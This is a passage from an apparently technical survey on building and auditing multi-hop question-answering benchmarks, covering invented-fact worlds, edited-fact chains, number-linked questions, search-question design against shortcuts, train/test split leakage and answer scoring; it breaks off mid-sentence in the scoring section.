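A builder who doesn't want to train a model can put invented facts in front of it. Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues (2025), in *PhantomWiki*, generate a new fictional community for each test:

1. A program creates family trees and then makes pairs of people friends at random.
2. It gives each person a name, a date of birth consistent with the family tree, one of over 300 jobs and one of over 600 hobbies.
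3. It writes a short article about each person from templates, with sentences such as "The hobby of David is birdwatching."
4. It builds questions by nesting relations, and at the same time writes each question as a query in Prolog, a logic programming language.
5. Prolog returns every correct answer.

The program creates each new world from a huge number of possibilities, so a model can't have memorised it. Jobs and hobbies alone give each person at least 300 × 600 = 180,000 combinations, so a community of 50 people has more than 10²⁶² possible assignments, even before counting friendships.

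This design also avoids two problems that affect real graphs. The program has a complete record of the facts in its world, so no correct answer is left out because a fact is missing. Fan-out isn't a problem either, because the model has to list all the answers and is scored by comparing its list with the correct one. Articles mention only immediate relatives, so "nephew" takes two steps (find a sibling, then that sibling's son) and "second cousin" takes five. Gong and colleagues count these steps rather than the relations named in the question.

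With 50 people, whose articles all fit in the prompt, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 27% when it answered immediately and 51% when it wrote out its reasoning. With 500 people, the scores were 17% and 41%. The prompts that asked for reasoning also included ten worked examples, which may account for part of the difference. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its scores will become outdated sooner than the finding that every model tested got worse as the number of steps increased.

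PhantomWiki's articles are written from templates and are much simpler than real text. Gong and colleagues tried having a language model write them, but it introduced factual errors, so they kept the templates. As a result, PhantomWiki tests little beyond whether a model can follow family relations through very plain sentences.

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, get more realistic text by renaming a part of Wikidata. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale. Related names change together, so the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale, and dates change too. A language model writes documents about the renamed entities, and a program then makes a second copy with the real names put back. The two sets have the same sentences, and each contains over 6,000 documents and 161,000 facts. *SynthWorlds* also includes 1,200 pairs of questions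 that need two to four facts. One pair asks who gave their name to the city where Ryan Reynolds, or his invented counterpart, was born.

The paired versions allow a simple measure of how much remembered facts help:

knowledge advantage = score with real names − score with invented names

Without any documents, the six models had F1 scores of about 20 with real names and about 0 with invented ones. The near-zero score confirms that the questions alone don't reveal which real entities the invented names replace.

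When the models received the right documents along with some distractors, they did equally well in both worlds, or slightly better in the invented one. Gu and colleagues suggest that remembered facts can interfere with reading. Real names helped again when the models had to retrieve the documents themselves. Compared with answering without documents, a single round of retrieval increased the advantage of real names by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, while alternating retrieval and reasoning reduced it by 5.2 and 10.3 points. Much of the remaining gap came from the retrieval system, which found the right documents less often when the names were unfamiliar.

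The advantage measures how much memory helps, not how well a model composes facts. Renaming also preserves some shortcuts. "University of Metrovale" reveals its city just as "University of Toronto" does, and a question that needs only one document still needs only one after renaming. These shortcuts raise both scores, so subtracting one from the other hides them.

### Changing one link of a real chain

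MQuAKE (2023), the source of the Fanta question, is a test of edited facts. Each item takes a chain from Wikidata, changes at least one link, and works out the answer that should follow. Fanta originally leads to the Coca-Cola Company and then to Atlanta. Suppose an edit makes PepsiCo the manufacturer. PepsiCo has its headquarters in Purchase, New York, so Purchase becomes the right answer. If the edit changes r1(e1) from e2 to e2′, the new answer is

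r2(e2′)

The edit can be a change to the model's weights or a statement that it receives with the question.

Editing a fact in the chain exposes a memorised answer. If the edit makes PepsiCo the maker of Fanta, a model that just associates Fanta with Atlanta will be wrong about where Fanta's maker is based. But "Atlanta" can also mean that the edit failed, so a tester needs to ask separately who makes Fanta and where PepsiCo is based. If the model answers "PepsiCo" and "Purchase" but still gives Atlanta for the two-hop question, it has the new fact and isn't using it.

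Edits made for different questions can also conflict. Editing a model separately for every question is slow, so testers often apply many edits at once. Suppose one question asks where the maker of Fanta has its headquarters, after an edit that makes PepsiCo the maker, and an edit for another question moves PepsiCo's headquarters to Oslo. The correct answer to the Fanta question is now Oslo, but the answer key still lists Purchase because the builder worked it out from the first edit alone. The test therefore marks a model wrong if it applies both edits and right if it applies only the first. MQuAKE-Remastered (2025), a corrected version of the benchmark, addresses conflicts like this.

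The problem grows with the number of edits. Suppose a benchmark uses 20,000 facts and a tester edits 1,000 of them, or 5%, chosen at random. A three-hop question with one edit of its own has two other links, and the chance that someone else's edit changes at least one of them is

1 − 0.95² = 9.8%

The true rate could be higher if many chains share the same popular facts. The remedy is to apply the whole batch of edits to the graph and then rerun every query. The resulting answer key is correct only for that batch, so a tester who uses a different batch has to recalculate it.

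Even a single edit can contradict facts outside its chain. In an example from Gong and colleagues, changing Mozart's birth year to 2025 would also require deleting from Beethoven's article the statement that the two may have met in 1787. Such a contradiction may make a model less likely to use the edited fact. Edited facts are therefore most useful for testing whether answers to related questions reflect an update. They test composition less directly, because a low score may result from the editing method.

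### Joining real facts through a number

Greenblatt's dataset from January 2026 needs neither training nor editing. Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Both facts are easy to find, but few texts would have any reason to mention Tesla and radon together. The questions combine three groups of templates:

- **Getting a number:** the atomic number of an element, the age at which someone died, a state's seats in the House of Representatives, or trivia such as how many plays Shakespeare wrote.
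- **Turning a number into an entity:** the element with that atomic number, the state that was that many places down the list to join the union, or the winner of an award in 1900 plus the number.
- **Continuing from the entity:** a state's motto, flower or number of counties, or the year or day of the month when an award winner was born.

The values for counties and days are numbers again, so a chain can continue to four hops. A builder can't get these chains by following links in Wikidata, because a number there is a value and can't be the subject of a triplet. The builder's program has to match equal values instead, and calculate an age from the dates of birth and death.

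Several rules block shortcuts. The 5% limit on what a model can score by always giving the most common answer also applies to the intermediate numbers in a chain. No question uses the same type of template twice, because that would allow questions like "What element has atomic number (the atomic number of oxygen)?", which contain their own answer. The rules also exclude phrases like "the 17th US president" because they work as names. Nobel Prize questions use only years with a single winner, to avoid fan-out.

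Any introductory text counts as an error. Repeating the question several times helped the strongest models about as much as filler did. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with and without a count from 1 to 300.

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

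With its best prompt, GPT-4 answered only 3.9% of the three-hop questions correctly. Filler contains no information about the question, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute before it answers. Reports of latent scores should therefore describe the prompt used.

Missing knowledge explains very little of the difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the chained questions when it could reason in writing. When a model knows nearly every fact, its ordinary accuracy and composability are almost equal.

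Greenblatt also compared questions that add facts with questions that chain them. Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time when asked for the sum of two numbers, such as an atomic number and an age at death, but 36% of the time when it had to name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum. The two sets of questions use slightly different facts, but the drop suggests that looking up facts in sequence is harder than looking up several at once.

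Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt tried to prevent it by starting the reply, putting 20 worked examples in the prompt and limiting the answer to 20 tokens. Gemini might still have done some hidden reasoning that the service relaying its answers left out. Greenblatt put the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at a bit less than 10%. Gemini's near-chance results on four-hop questions are evidence against hidden reasoning, which would have made those questions easy.

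The choice of facts affects the result too. On a set limited to better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% on two-hop questions, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. The hop count also doesn't include every step needed to answer a question. "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + the atomic number of rubidium)?" counts as two hops but also requires addition.

### Newer models

Later models have scored much higher. In an informal comparison of two OpenAI models from 2026, Subramani wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Subramani instructed the models not to reason, and the service reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. Astra was never worse than Sol. One group of prompts starts from an airport named after an inventor and asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Each longer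 version replaces a name with a description.

| Where the chain starts | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, whose airport it is | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube, which leads to Belgrade | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm, which leads to the Danube | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein, who was born in Ulm | 6 | 20% | 0% |

The last row is the most informative because Einstein's birthplace is very well known, so a lack of knowledge can hardly explain the fall from 62% to 20%. The extra step itself seems to cause the drop. The fall from 70% to 62% could be chance, since each prompt was run 50 times.

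Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops, including some fairly rare facts, and Sol two or three. These limits are rough, because running one question 50 times measures how reliably a model answers that question, not similar ones, and several of the 24 prompts share most of a chain. The questions also differ from Greenblatt's, so the percentages can't extend the earlier table. Still, the difference between Astra and Sol is far too large to be due to sampling. Subramani ran the comparison after early estimates gave Astra a time horizon of about 30 minutes without written reasoning, compared with two or three minutes for earlier models.

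One proposed explanation is that Astra is a looped transformer, which could look up a fact, pass the result through the same layers again, and look up the next fact. That would fit the experiments with small models, although Raschka treats the details of Astra's architecture as rumour. Zhang and Chen's results are a reason for caution, because looping alone did little for their models when they were trained on every token.

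### Choosing between the designs

A success with invented facts is stronger evidence than a failure. If a model combines a newly invented fact with one it already knew, it can't have memorised the answer. A failure may only reflect how the model learned the new fact. GPT-4o was at chance when combining two invented facts, yet it usually combined the real facts in SOCRATES when the bridge was a country. The two tests use different questions, but anyone judging by the first alone would have badly underestimated the model.

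Number links suit a closed-book test of a finished model, because the facts come from its original training and the tester needs no access to its weights. A failure on these questions tells the tester more, provided the model can answer each single-hop question. Neither kind of trivia closely matches the unwritten planning that some people worry a model could do. The researchers who ran the invented-fact experiments point out that the facts needed for such planning may already be in the model's prompt, or may be much more prominent in its memory than the birthplace of a stranger's spouse.

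A renamed world is the better choice when the model is given documents to read, especially with a real-name version for comparison. The builder still has to remove passages one at a time, as with any text benchmark, because one document may still be enough to answer the whole question.

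## Questions for models that can search

Number-linked questions are hard to answer from memory, but easy for a model with a search tool, like any chain that starts from a name. "Where did the founder of Miu Miu study?" takes at most two searches, and perhaps one, because a page about the founder probably covers both facts. Adding hops mostly adds easy searches.

A distinctive phrase can make the search even shorter. *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a long question about a Canadian union leader of the 1980s, with clues about an airport, a lake and a pickleball player of the same name. The question also repeats his remark that people "want to work, not protest". A model searched for those words in its second round and found Jack Munro's name in the results, so it didn't need the other clues.

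### Replacing names with descriptions

The usual remedy is to replace names, dates and numbers with descriptions, which leaves the model nothing exact to search for. *DeepResearch-9K* (2026) does this at three levels. The lightest turns "Beijing" into "the capital of China", the middle one bans names and exact dates for one or two key entities, and the heaviest removes every name and nests the descriptions inside one another. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) also makes quantities vague and deletes clues that reveal too much. *BMGQ* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes pairs of clues vaguer when they reveal too much in combination, such as an award and its year.

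Light rewording achieves little, since any current model can name the capital of China. The drawback of heavier rewording is that a vaguer description fits more things. The table shows two rounds of rewording on a question about a motor race, adapted from an example in *Wikidata Search Traces*.

| Wording | Quickest route | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Which race of the 1986 Formula One season took place at the Circuit de Monaco? | Search for the words of the question | 1 |
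| Which race of the 1986 Formula One season took place on a street circuit? | Look up the season's calendar | 3 (Monaco, Detroit and Adelaide) |
| Which Formula One race took place on a street circuit in a season when a British driver won the Belgian Grand Prix? | List the Belgian winners, then check each season | More than a dozen |

Each round makes the search longer and allows more correct answers. The builder then has to add clues until only the Monaco race fits. An exact lap time would identify the race, but the model could also search for that time directly.

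Some builders check for ambiguity as they write the questions. In *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), the model that rewrites a question checks after each round whether it still has a single answer. The AllSpark Team's *Iris* (2026) requires every description to identify its entity uniquely, which rules out a description like "a street circuit". This rule helps keep the answer unique, but it also lets a model work out each hidden name separately, without combining clues.

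### DeepDive

Lu and colleagues made 3,250 questions from two graphs, KILT, which draws on Wikipedia, and AMiner, which covers academic research. Their program works as follows:

1. It walks five to nine steps through the graph. At each step it considers only entities with four to eight outgoing links, because entities with more tend to be famous and predictable, and those with fewer can leave the walk stuck.
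2. A language model picks the candidate that best fits the path so far.
3. The program adds attributes such as dates and places to each entity on the path, and takes one attribute of the last entity as the answer.
4. Gemini 2.5 Pro turns the path into a question with vague clues.
5. GPT-4o tries the question four times with basic search, and the program drops it if any attempt succeeds.

None of these steps tests whether the vague question still has only one answer. The last step could increase the share of faulty questions, because GPT-4o will also fail four times if the answer key is wrong.

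Lu and colleagues used the questions to train QwQ-32B, an open model. They tested it on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult search questions that people wrote for OpenAI. Before this training, the model scored 1.3% with browsing. It reached 9.5% after learning from examples of successful searches, and 15.3% after reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers.

They also repeated each training stage with HotpotQA questions instead. After the reinforcement-learning stage, the model trained on graph questions scored 12.0% on a sample of 266 BrowseComp questions, compared with 9.2% for the one trained on HotpotQA. That gap is only about seven questions, but the graph questions also led to better results on three other benchmarks and in the earlier stage, so the advantage is probably real.

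A separate set of 3,272 questions, which annotators wrote with help from OpenAI's o3 model, raised the BrowseComp score to 22.2%. The annotators modelled these questions on BrowseComp, so the gain may come partly from similarity to the test. They discarded any question for which they found several plausible answers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are still much easier than BrowseComp's.

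### Four shortcuts in search questions

Deng and colleagues explain why a long chain doesn't guarantee a long search. They treat a question as a set of clues, and call a subset of the clues identifying if only the right answer satisfies all of them. For a solver that never guesses and knows nothing about the topic beforehand,

searches needed ≥ min over identifying subsets P of max(M(P), d(P))

Here M(P) is the smallest number of searches that can confirm every clue in P, and d(P) is the length of the longest chain of searches in which each one depends on a name or fact found by the previous one. The minimum is taken over every subset of clues that identifies the answer, so one easy subset makes the whole question easy. A question with ten clues may take a single search if two of them identify the answer and one page confirms both.

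They list four shortcuts, each with a question on which a model took it:

| Shortcut | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence co-coverage: one source confirms several clues | A single search result named a Samoan holding company and confirmed several facts about it |
| Single-clue selectivity: one clue is almost enough | A question gave four clues to a year, but a search on the first regular colour broadcasts on US television pointed to 1951 |
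| Exposed constants: the question contains something exact to search for | The union leader's remark led straight to his name |
| Prior-knowledge binding: the model recognises the answer | A model proposed Cleopatra before it had searched for anything |

Evidence co-coverage is the open-web version of the single-passage shortcut in HotpotQA. It is harder to prevent because the question builder doesn't choose which pages the model finds.

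To see whether models take these shortcuts, Deng and colleagues record how many searches each successful run used, the round in which the answer first appears in the results or the model's own text, and whether the model named the answer before it appeared in any result. Three annotators checked the last measure by hand. They confirmed that the model had named the answer first in 89 of 100 flagged runs, and found the same behaviour in 3 of 100 others.

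The next table shows these measures for 200 questions from each of four sources, using the model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. One source is *OpenSeeker* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which replaced names with vague descriptions to stop models from searching for keywords.

| Questions from | Searches | Round when answer first appears | Model names answer first | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 47.7 | 15.5 | 7.4% | 94.0% |
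| *DeepResearch-9K* | 47.8 | 3.4 | 27.3% | 49.5% |
| Du and colleagues | 84.7 | 9.3 | 31.9% | 67.5% |
| Deng and colleagues | 141.0 | 46.9 | 10.7% | 60.5% |

Successful runs on Du and colleagues' questions took 85 searches on average, but in almost a third of these runs the model named the answer before finding it. Many searches can therefore mean that the model guessed early and spent the rest of the run confirming its guess. The round in which the answer appears is also an imperfect measure, because pages mention famous entities more often than obscure ones, so an answer can turn up early without the model noticing it.

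### How FORT-Searcher builds its questions

The pipeline has four stages, which together address all four shortcuts.

1. **Choose an obscure answer and a loop.** The program picks a starting entity from Wikidata, preferably one without an English Wikipedia page. It also has a library of small loops mined from Wikidata, which leaves out duplicates and loops that run through hubs. A chain normally has to start from a name, but a loop can be described without one, as in "Which architect designed a theatre whose first manager married the architect's sister?" If the starting entity is in a loop, the graph for the question begins there.
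2. **Collect facts from different places.** The program adds up to 20 entities, using Wikidata, web pages, databases, Google Scholar and Google Maps. It also derives facts that no single page is likely to state, such as the age gap between a researcher and their adviser. A language model then favours facts that reveal little individually. For Marie Curie, it would choose "worked at a university in France" over her Nobel Prizes in two sciences.
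3. **Write the question.** The program hides the names of intermediate entities and blurs exact values. For example, 1863 becomes "the second half of the nineteenth century", and 42 becomes a multiple of six.
4. **Let a strong model attack it.** If the model solves the draft in fewer than 30 searches, the program looks for the shortcut and removes it. If the model fails, the program makes the clues more precise. Each draft gets at most one revision.

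One draft question asked for the director of a film released in the same year as an aviation incident. The clues were that the Soviet Union had shot something down, that the flight came from a place with four runways, and that the digits of the film's running time added up to 10. The first two clues identified the year, and the running time then left few films. The revised question mentions only "a certain country during the Cold War" and an international airport, and gives the sum of the digits only as a multiple of 5. For films of 100 to 199 minutes, the new digit clue alone doubles the number of possible running times from 10 to 20.

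Another draft's clues about a politician were so vague that they also fitted someone else, so the revision changed "a certain European capital" to the capital of a federal republic in Central Europe.

Revision fixed 70% of the drafts with shortcuts. Across all of these drafts, the average number of searches rose from 28.7 to 55.6, and the average round in which the answer first appeared rose from 5.4 to 12.1. After revision, the model also solved 40% of the drafts it had previously failed to solve.

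Deng and colleagues had annotators check 50 successful revisions of drafts with shortcuts and 50 of unsolved drafts. Among the drafts with shortcuts, the share with a unique answer fell from 96% to 92% after revision. Among the unsolved drafts, where revision made the clues more precise, it rose from 72% to 90%. Both changes fit the trade-off in the motor-race example, although the drop is only two questions.

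Removing six of the pipeline's safeguards, one after another, eventually raised the share of questions solved from 64.2% to 92.0% and reduced the number of searches from 92.3 to 30.7. In a separate test, removing only the blurring of exact values moved the answer's first appearance from round 16.1 to round 9.3. Removing either obscure entities or derived facts had a smaller effect.

Training on successful searches from these questions raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's BrowseComp score from 62.9% to 83.3%, close to the 84.4% of the larger model that ran the searches. Most of that gain can't be credited to removing shortcuts, because copying a stronger model helps with any questions. In a fairer comparison, Deng and colleagues trained one model on 3,000 runs from their own questions and another on 3,000 runs from older datasets, with the same average number of searches. The first scored 63.9% and the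 second 60.7%. A 3-point difference in a single test run could be partly chance, but a smaller model also scored 7 points lower when trained on questions made without the six safeguards.

### Growing a question on a frozen graph

*Wikidata Search Traces* checks every change to a question against a February 2026 snapshot of Wikidata instead of relying on a model to find faults. The snapshot has about 48 million entities and 262 million facts. Each question starts from a known answer. At each step, a language model chooses a name to hide and replaces it with one to three conditions, chosen only from sets that a program has already tested. The answer must remain the only entity that fits the whole question, and removing any new condition must allow at least one other entity to fit.

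The example about the 1986 Monaco race reached 16 relations after ten steps. The first step described the race by its circuit and season, and the next five went like this:

| Step | Name hidden | Conditions that replace it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Circuit de Monaco | A street circuit; used for auto racing |
| 3 | 1986 season | Included the 1986 Belgian Grand Prix |
| 4 | 1986 Belgian Grand Prix | Won by Nigel Mansell; held at Spa-Francorchamps |
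| 5 | Nigel Mansell | Racing driver; raced at Le Mans; won the BBC Sports Personality of the Year award |
| 6 | Spa-Francorchamps | In the province of Liège |

The program favours conditions that narrow down the answer only slightly on their own. For example, "street circuit" matches 149 entities in the snapshot, and taking part in the Le Mans race matches 2,331.

The 2,160 starting entities yielded 2,003 tested graphs, which led to 1,498 accepted questions. The researchers note that the tests guarantee a unique answer only within the snapshot, and that no person has measured how faithfully the accepted questions express their graphs.

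Their example shows that both gaps matter. The finished question asks how many laps the race lasted, and the expected answer is 78. But the Detroit and Adelaide races that season were also on street circuits, and they lasted 63 and 82 laps. The query returned only Monaco, presumably because the snapshot lacks some fact about the other two.

Another problem is that the question describes the Belgian winner as coming from the same motorsport discipline as Jos Verstappen. In the graph that discipline is endurance racing, but most readers will think of Formula One, which fits every driver who won a Formula One race in Belgium.

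These problems matter less when a model can search the same snapshot, as the models in the researchers' tests could. The researchers gave two models 50 single-fact questions and 50 multi-hop questions, with two ways of using the same 13 search functions. A model can call the functions directly, which puts every result into the conversation. It can also call them from Python code, storing the results in variables and reading only what it prints.

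| Model | Method | Single facts | Multi-hop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | Direct calls | 40 | 9 | 49 |
| gpt-6-luna | Code | 42 | 19 | 61 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Direct calls | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Code | 46 | 28 | 74 |

Code helped the models search further. On multi-hop questions, gpt-6-luna reached the entity the question describes 35 times with code and 17 times without. When it did, it answered correctly about half the time with either method. It also averaged 15,575 calls to the graph per question with code and 13 without, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of storing results from that of searching more. A score on search questions therefore depends heavily on the tools, so a report should describe them.

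### Graph queries and attacking models

A graph query can test every entity in the graph and prove that only one fits, but it doesn't cover the open web. It will miss a race whose entry is incomplete, or a web page that confirms five clues at once. A strong model that tries to answer the question works with the actual wording and web, but it finds only the shortcuts it happens to use.

Models have different knowledge, so they find different shortcuts. *Avoiding What Your Teacher Already Knows* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked three models whether they were familiar with each of 5,995 entities. Any two models gave the same answer for 84% to 90% of the entities, so a builder who relied on one model's answers would misjudge another's for the remaining 10% to 16%. These answers are only self-reports, but they predicted Kimi-K3's accuracy. Without searching, it answered 84% of questions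 correctly when it reported knowing the entity the question was built from, and 57% when it reported not knowing it.

Failed attacks are also hard to interpret, because a question may be unsolved for being difficult or for being faulty. Builders have tried several ways to tell the difference:

- Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBrowseComp*, have six models answer each question three times and discard it if more than 80% of the answers agree on the same "wrong" one. That takes at least 15 identical answers out of 18, so a question with three equally good alternatives would probably pass.
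- Qiu and colleagues split a question into clues and check every rival answer against each. They keep the question only if the intended answer scores highest. A rival that is correct but poorly documented could score lower and go unnoticed.
- Du and colleagues and *Iris* keep a question if a model fails it from memory but solves it when given the collected evidence. This catches broken chains. It is a weak test for other answers, because the builder collected the evidence around the intended one.

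Searching can also improve the facts before anyone writes a question. StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes triplets from Wikidata5M and CN-DBpedia, a Chinese graph, as incomplete and sometimes outdated. StepFun's program therefore searches the web for every link it plans to use, confirming the fact and adding detail. This could have caught François Bayrou's departure from office in the MegaWikiQA example. But the program searches only for facts already in the chain, so it doesn't look for other answers.

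In *LoHoSearch*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine the methods. They check that each question has a single answer in a graph of 7.62 million Wikipedia entities, have several search models look for alternative answers, and give the surviving questions to human annotators. The annotators could confirm a single answer for only 70.8% of the questions. For the rest, they found no alternative but couldn't rule one out. The features that make a question hard to search also make it hard to verify that its answer is unique.

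### Questions for training and questions for measurement

Most of these pipelines exist to train models, including those built by Lu, Deng, Du and their colleagues and those described in *Iris*, *Step-DeepResearch* and *Wikidata Search Traces*. Training can tolerate a fair number of faults, because builders usually keep only the runs that end in the expected answer. In *Wikidata Search Traces*, a small model with hints from the graph solved 672 of 1,224 multi-hop questions, and the training data excludes the rest.

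In Deng and colleagues' audit, 6% to 10% of the final questions had more than one plausible answer. Such questions do little harm in training, but a benchmark that includes them could mark correct answers wrong and keep even a perfect model below 100%.

Filtering by difficulty also affects training data and benchmarks differently. StepFun drops every question that QwQ-32B can solve, which makes sense because the model it trains has the same base as QwQ-32B. A benchmark filtered that way would be biased against QwQ-32B and probably against closely related models. Zhao and colleagues' benchmark has some of this risk, since they removed questions that a single model, DeepSeek-V3.2, solved repeatedly.

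*LoHoSearch* and *EvoBrowseComp* were built to test models, and both were hard for the models of mid-2026. GPT-5.5 had the highest score on *LoHoSearch*'s 544 questions, at 34.7%. On *EvoBrowseComp*, whose 800 answers depend on information from 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.2% with search and 9.0% without. The low score without search is good evidence that memory alone is not enough.

The quality of the *EvoBrowseComp* questions is less certain. Reviewers passed 87.8% of a sample of 400, but they worked from the evidence the pipeline collected and did not search for other answers. The true share of faulty questions could therefore be higher than 12%.

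## Splitting, scoring and auditing a finished benchmark

To divide a benchmark into training and test sets, builders usually shuffle the questions and hold some back for testing. When the questions are generated from templates, this puts the same wordings in both sets.

### How templates leak

Suppose the training set has 500 questions of the form "Where did the founder of [X] study?", each with a query that follows "founded by" and then "educated at". A system can learn to match this wording to this chain. If a test question uses the same wording with a new company, the system only has to put the new name into the query it has learned. A high score on such questions shows that the system can recognise familiar wordings, but doesn't show that it can work out a chain from a sentence.

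*Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that turns English questions into SQL, a database query language, only by choosing a query template from the training set and filling its gaps with words from the question. The system can't produce a query with a new structure, yet it was competitive with earlier systems on several datasets. The paper therefore proposes a query split, in which the builder replaces the names in each query with placeholders and puts all questions with the same resulting query on the same side of the train/test split. The template system fails completely under this split, and leading systems of the time also struggled.

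The problem also affects questions built from knowledge graphs. Linjordet and Balog (2020) used 894,499 template-made questions about DBpedia in *Sanitizing Synthetic Training Data Generation for Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs*. Their systems did worse when the test templates were absent from training, but they still generalised a little, and more training templates helped. *Knowledge Graph Question Answering Datasets and Their Generalizability* (2022) reports that systems also generalised poorly on new splits of QALD and LC-QuAD 2.0. But a new split isn't always harder, as scores could rise on a rebalanced version of the original LC-QuAD.

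Variants of one question should therefore stay on the same side of the split. In their PathQuestion audit, Hernandez and colleagues assigned each family of reworded questions entirely to training, development or test. Some links between questions are less obvious than shared wording. *MemToC* (2026), a benchmark about conflicts between a model's memory and its tools, also groups questions when the answer to one is the main entity of another. Of its 605 questions, 412 belong to a group of two or more, and two people settled 58 unclear cases.

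Some overlap between training and test questions may be harmless. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) breaks down a medical model's accuracy by the longest run of triplets that a test question shares with any training question. Accuracy was 82.0% with no shared triplets and 78.4% with three in a row, so the overlap showed no sign of helping. However, the 78.4% figure is imprecise because only 1.0% of the test questions had a three-triplet match. Any builder who stores the chains can produce the same breakdown.

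### GrailQA's three levels

Gu, Sadler and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond I.I.D*, designed a dataset that tests three kinds of generalisation separately. GrailQA has 64,331 questions about Freebase, each with a formal query. The levels depend on the query's relations, entity types and functions such as counting, but not on which entities it names:

- **I.i.d.** (independent and identically distributed): training covers all of these parts, and the test questions are a random sample of the same kind as the training questions.
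- **Compositional**: training covers all the parts, but not this combination.
- **Zero-shot**: training lacks at least one of the parts.

Half of the test questions are zero-shot and come from subject areas absent from training. The other half is split equally between the other two levels. The table shows F1 scores for two designs, one that ranks candidate queries and one that writes a query piece by piece. Each used either BERT or GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same vector regardless of context.

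| System | I.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks queries, BERT | 67.0 | 53.9 | 55.7 |
| Ranks queries, GloVe | 67.3 | 47.8 | 33.8 |
| Writes queries, BERT | 53.9 | 36.0 | 29.3 |
| Writes queries, GloVe | 51.6 | 18.5 | 3.1 |

BERT and GloVe would have looked equally good on a random split, but the gap between them on the zero-shot questions is 22 points for one design and 26 for the other.

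GrailQA's levels are not a strict scale of difficulty, since the best system did slightly better on zero-shot questions than on compositional ones. About 69% of GrailQA questions use only one relation, so the compositional score doesn't measure only the ability to join hops. "Zero-shot" means only that the subjects are missing from the dataset's own training questions, and a current language model will have been trained on other text about most of them.

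### How CFQ makes the combinations differ

A builder who holds out some combinations may still leave very similar ones in training. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) measures how different the training and test sets are. It calls the building blocks of a question atoms and the ways of joining them compounds. For example, a system could train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then be tested on "Who produced Inception?" The system has seen all the words and patterns, but not "who" paired with "produced".

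If pₖ is the share of atom or compound k in training, and qₖ its share in the test set, the divergence between the two sides is

1 − Σ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α)

The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical in the training and test sets, and 1 when the two sets have nothing in common. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. With α at 0.1, whether a compound occurs in training at all matters much more than how often it occurs. Suppose there are only two compounds and one makes up 90% of the test set. The divergence is 0.15 if that compound makes up 10% of training, but 0.87 if training lacks it completely.

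The CFQ dataset has 239,357 questions about Freebase, and a program records the rules that produced each one. The task is to write the SPARQL query for each question, with placeholders instead of names. Another program builds the split one question at a time, keeping the atom divergence at or below 0.02 and making the compound divergence as large as it can (about 0.7).

Three systems scored 97% to 99% on a random split and 15% to 19% on average over three of these splits. The training sets were the same size, about 96,000 questions. The systems scored 29% to 37% on one of the three splits, so the other two must have been much harder. A builder should therefore make several splits and report the score on each.

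All three systems learned the task from scratch, so the size of the drop doesn't carry over to current language models, but the same design can still be used. For chains, a builder could put "founded by" with "educated at" and "director" with "place of birth" in training, and keep "founded by" with "place of birth" for the test. The wordings need to be split separately, because a new chain can still use a sentence pattern seen in training.

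### Scoring the answers

**Exact match** scoring rejects correct answers that are written differently from the answer key. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* gives the example of a WebQSP question about what the Australian dollar is called. The answer key lists "AUD", so "Australian dollar" counts as wrong.

**Alias lists** solve this but can accept wrong answers. Yang and colleagues ignore capitals, accents, articles and punctuation, and count a reply as correct if it contains any of the answer's Wikidata names as whole words. For the golfer Jack Nicklaus, these names include "Bear" and "Karnak", so a reply naming the American football coach Bear Bryant would be marked correct. Accepting a name anywhere in the reply also rewards hedging. Asked for a national anthem, one model listed "O Canada", "The Star-Spangled Banner" and "God Save the Queen", which would be marked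 correct for any of three countries. Yang and colleagues remove such replies, along with any that give the bridge entity before the answer.

**Several correct answers** call for a comparison of lists. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are in the key, recall is the share of the key that the model found, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Scoring against an answer key works only if the key is complete. One PathQuestion-Large question asks for the parents of the people nominated for awards for *Spider-Man 2*. The answer key lists only the two parents of the director, Sam Raimi, but the larger graph also lists the writer Michael Chabon as a nominee. A model that names all four parents has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%, although every answer fits the question's chain of relations.

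**A language model as judge** can recognise that "AUD" and "Australian dollar" mean the same thing, but it can also be too generous. If the key is "University of Milan" and the reply is "Bocconi University in Milan", a judge might accept the reply because both are universities in the same city. Such errors matter most when scores are low. Suppose a model is right on 10% of questions and the judge accepts 5% of wrong answers. The reported score is then

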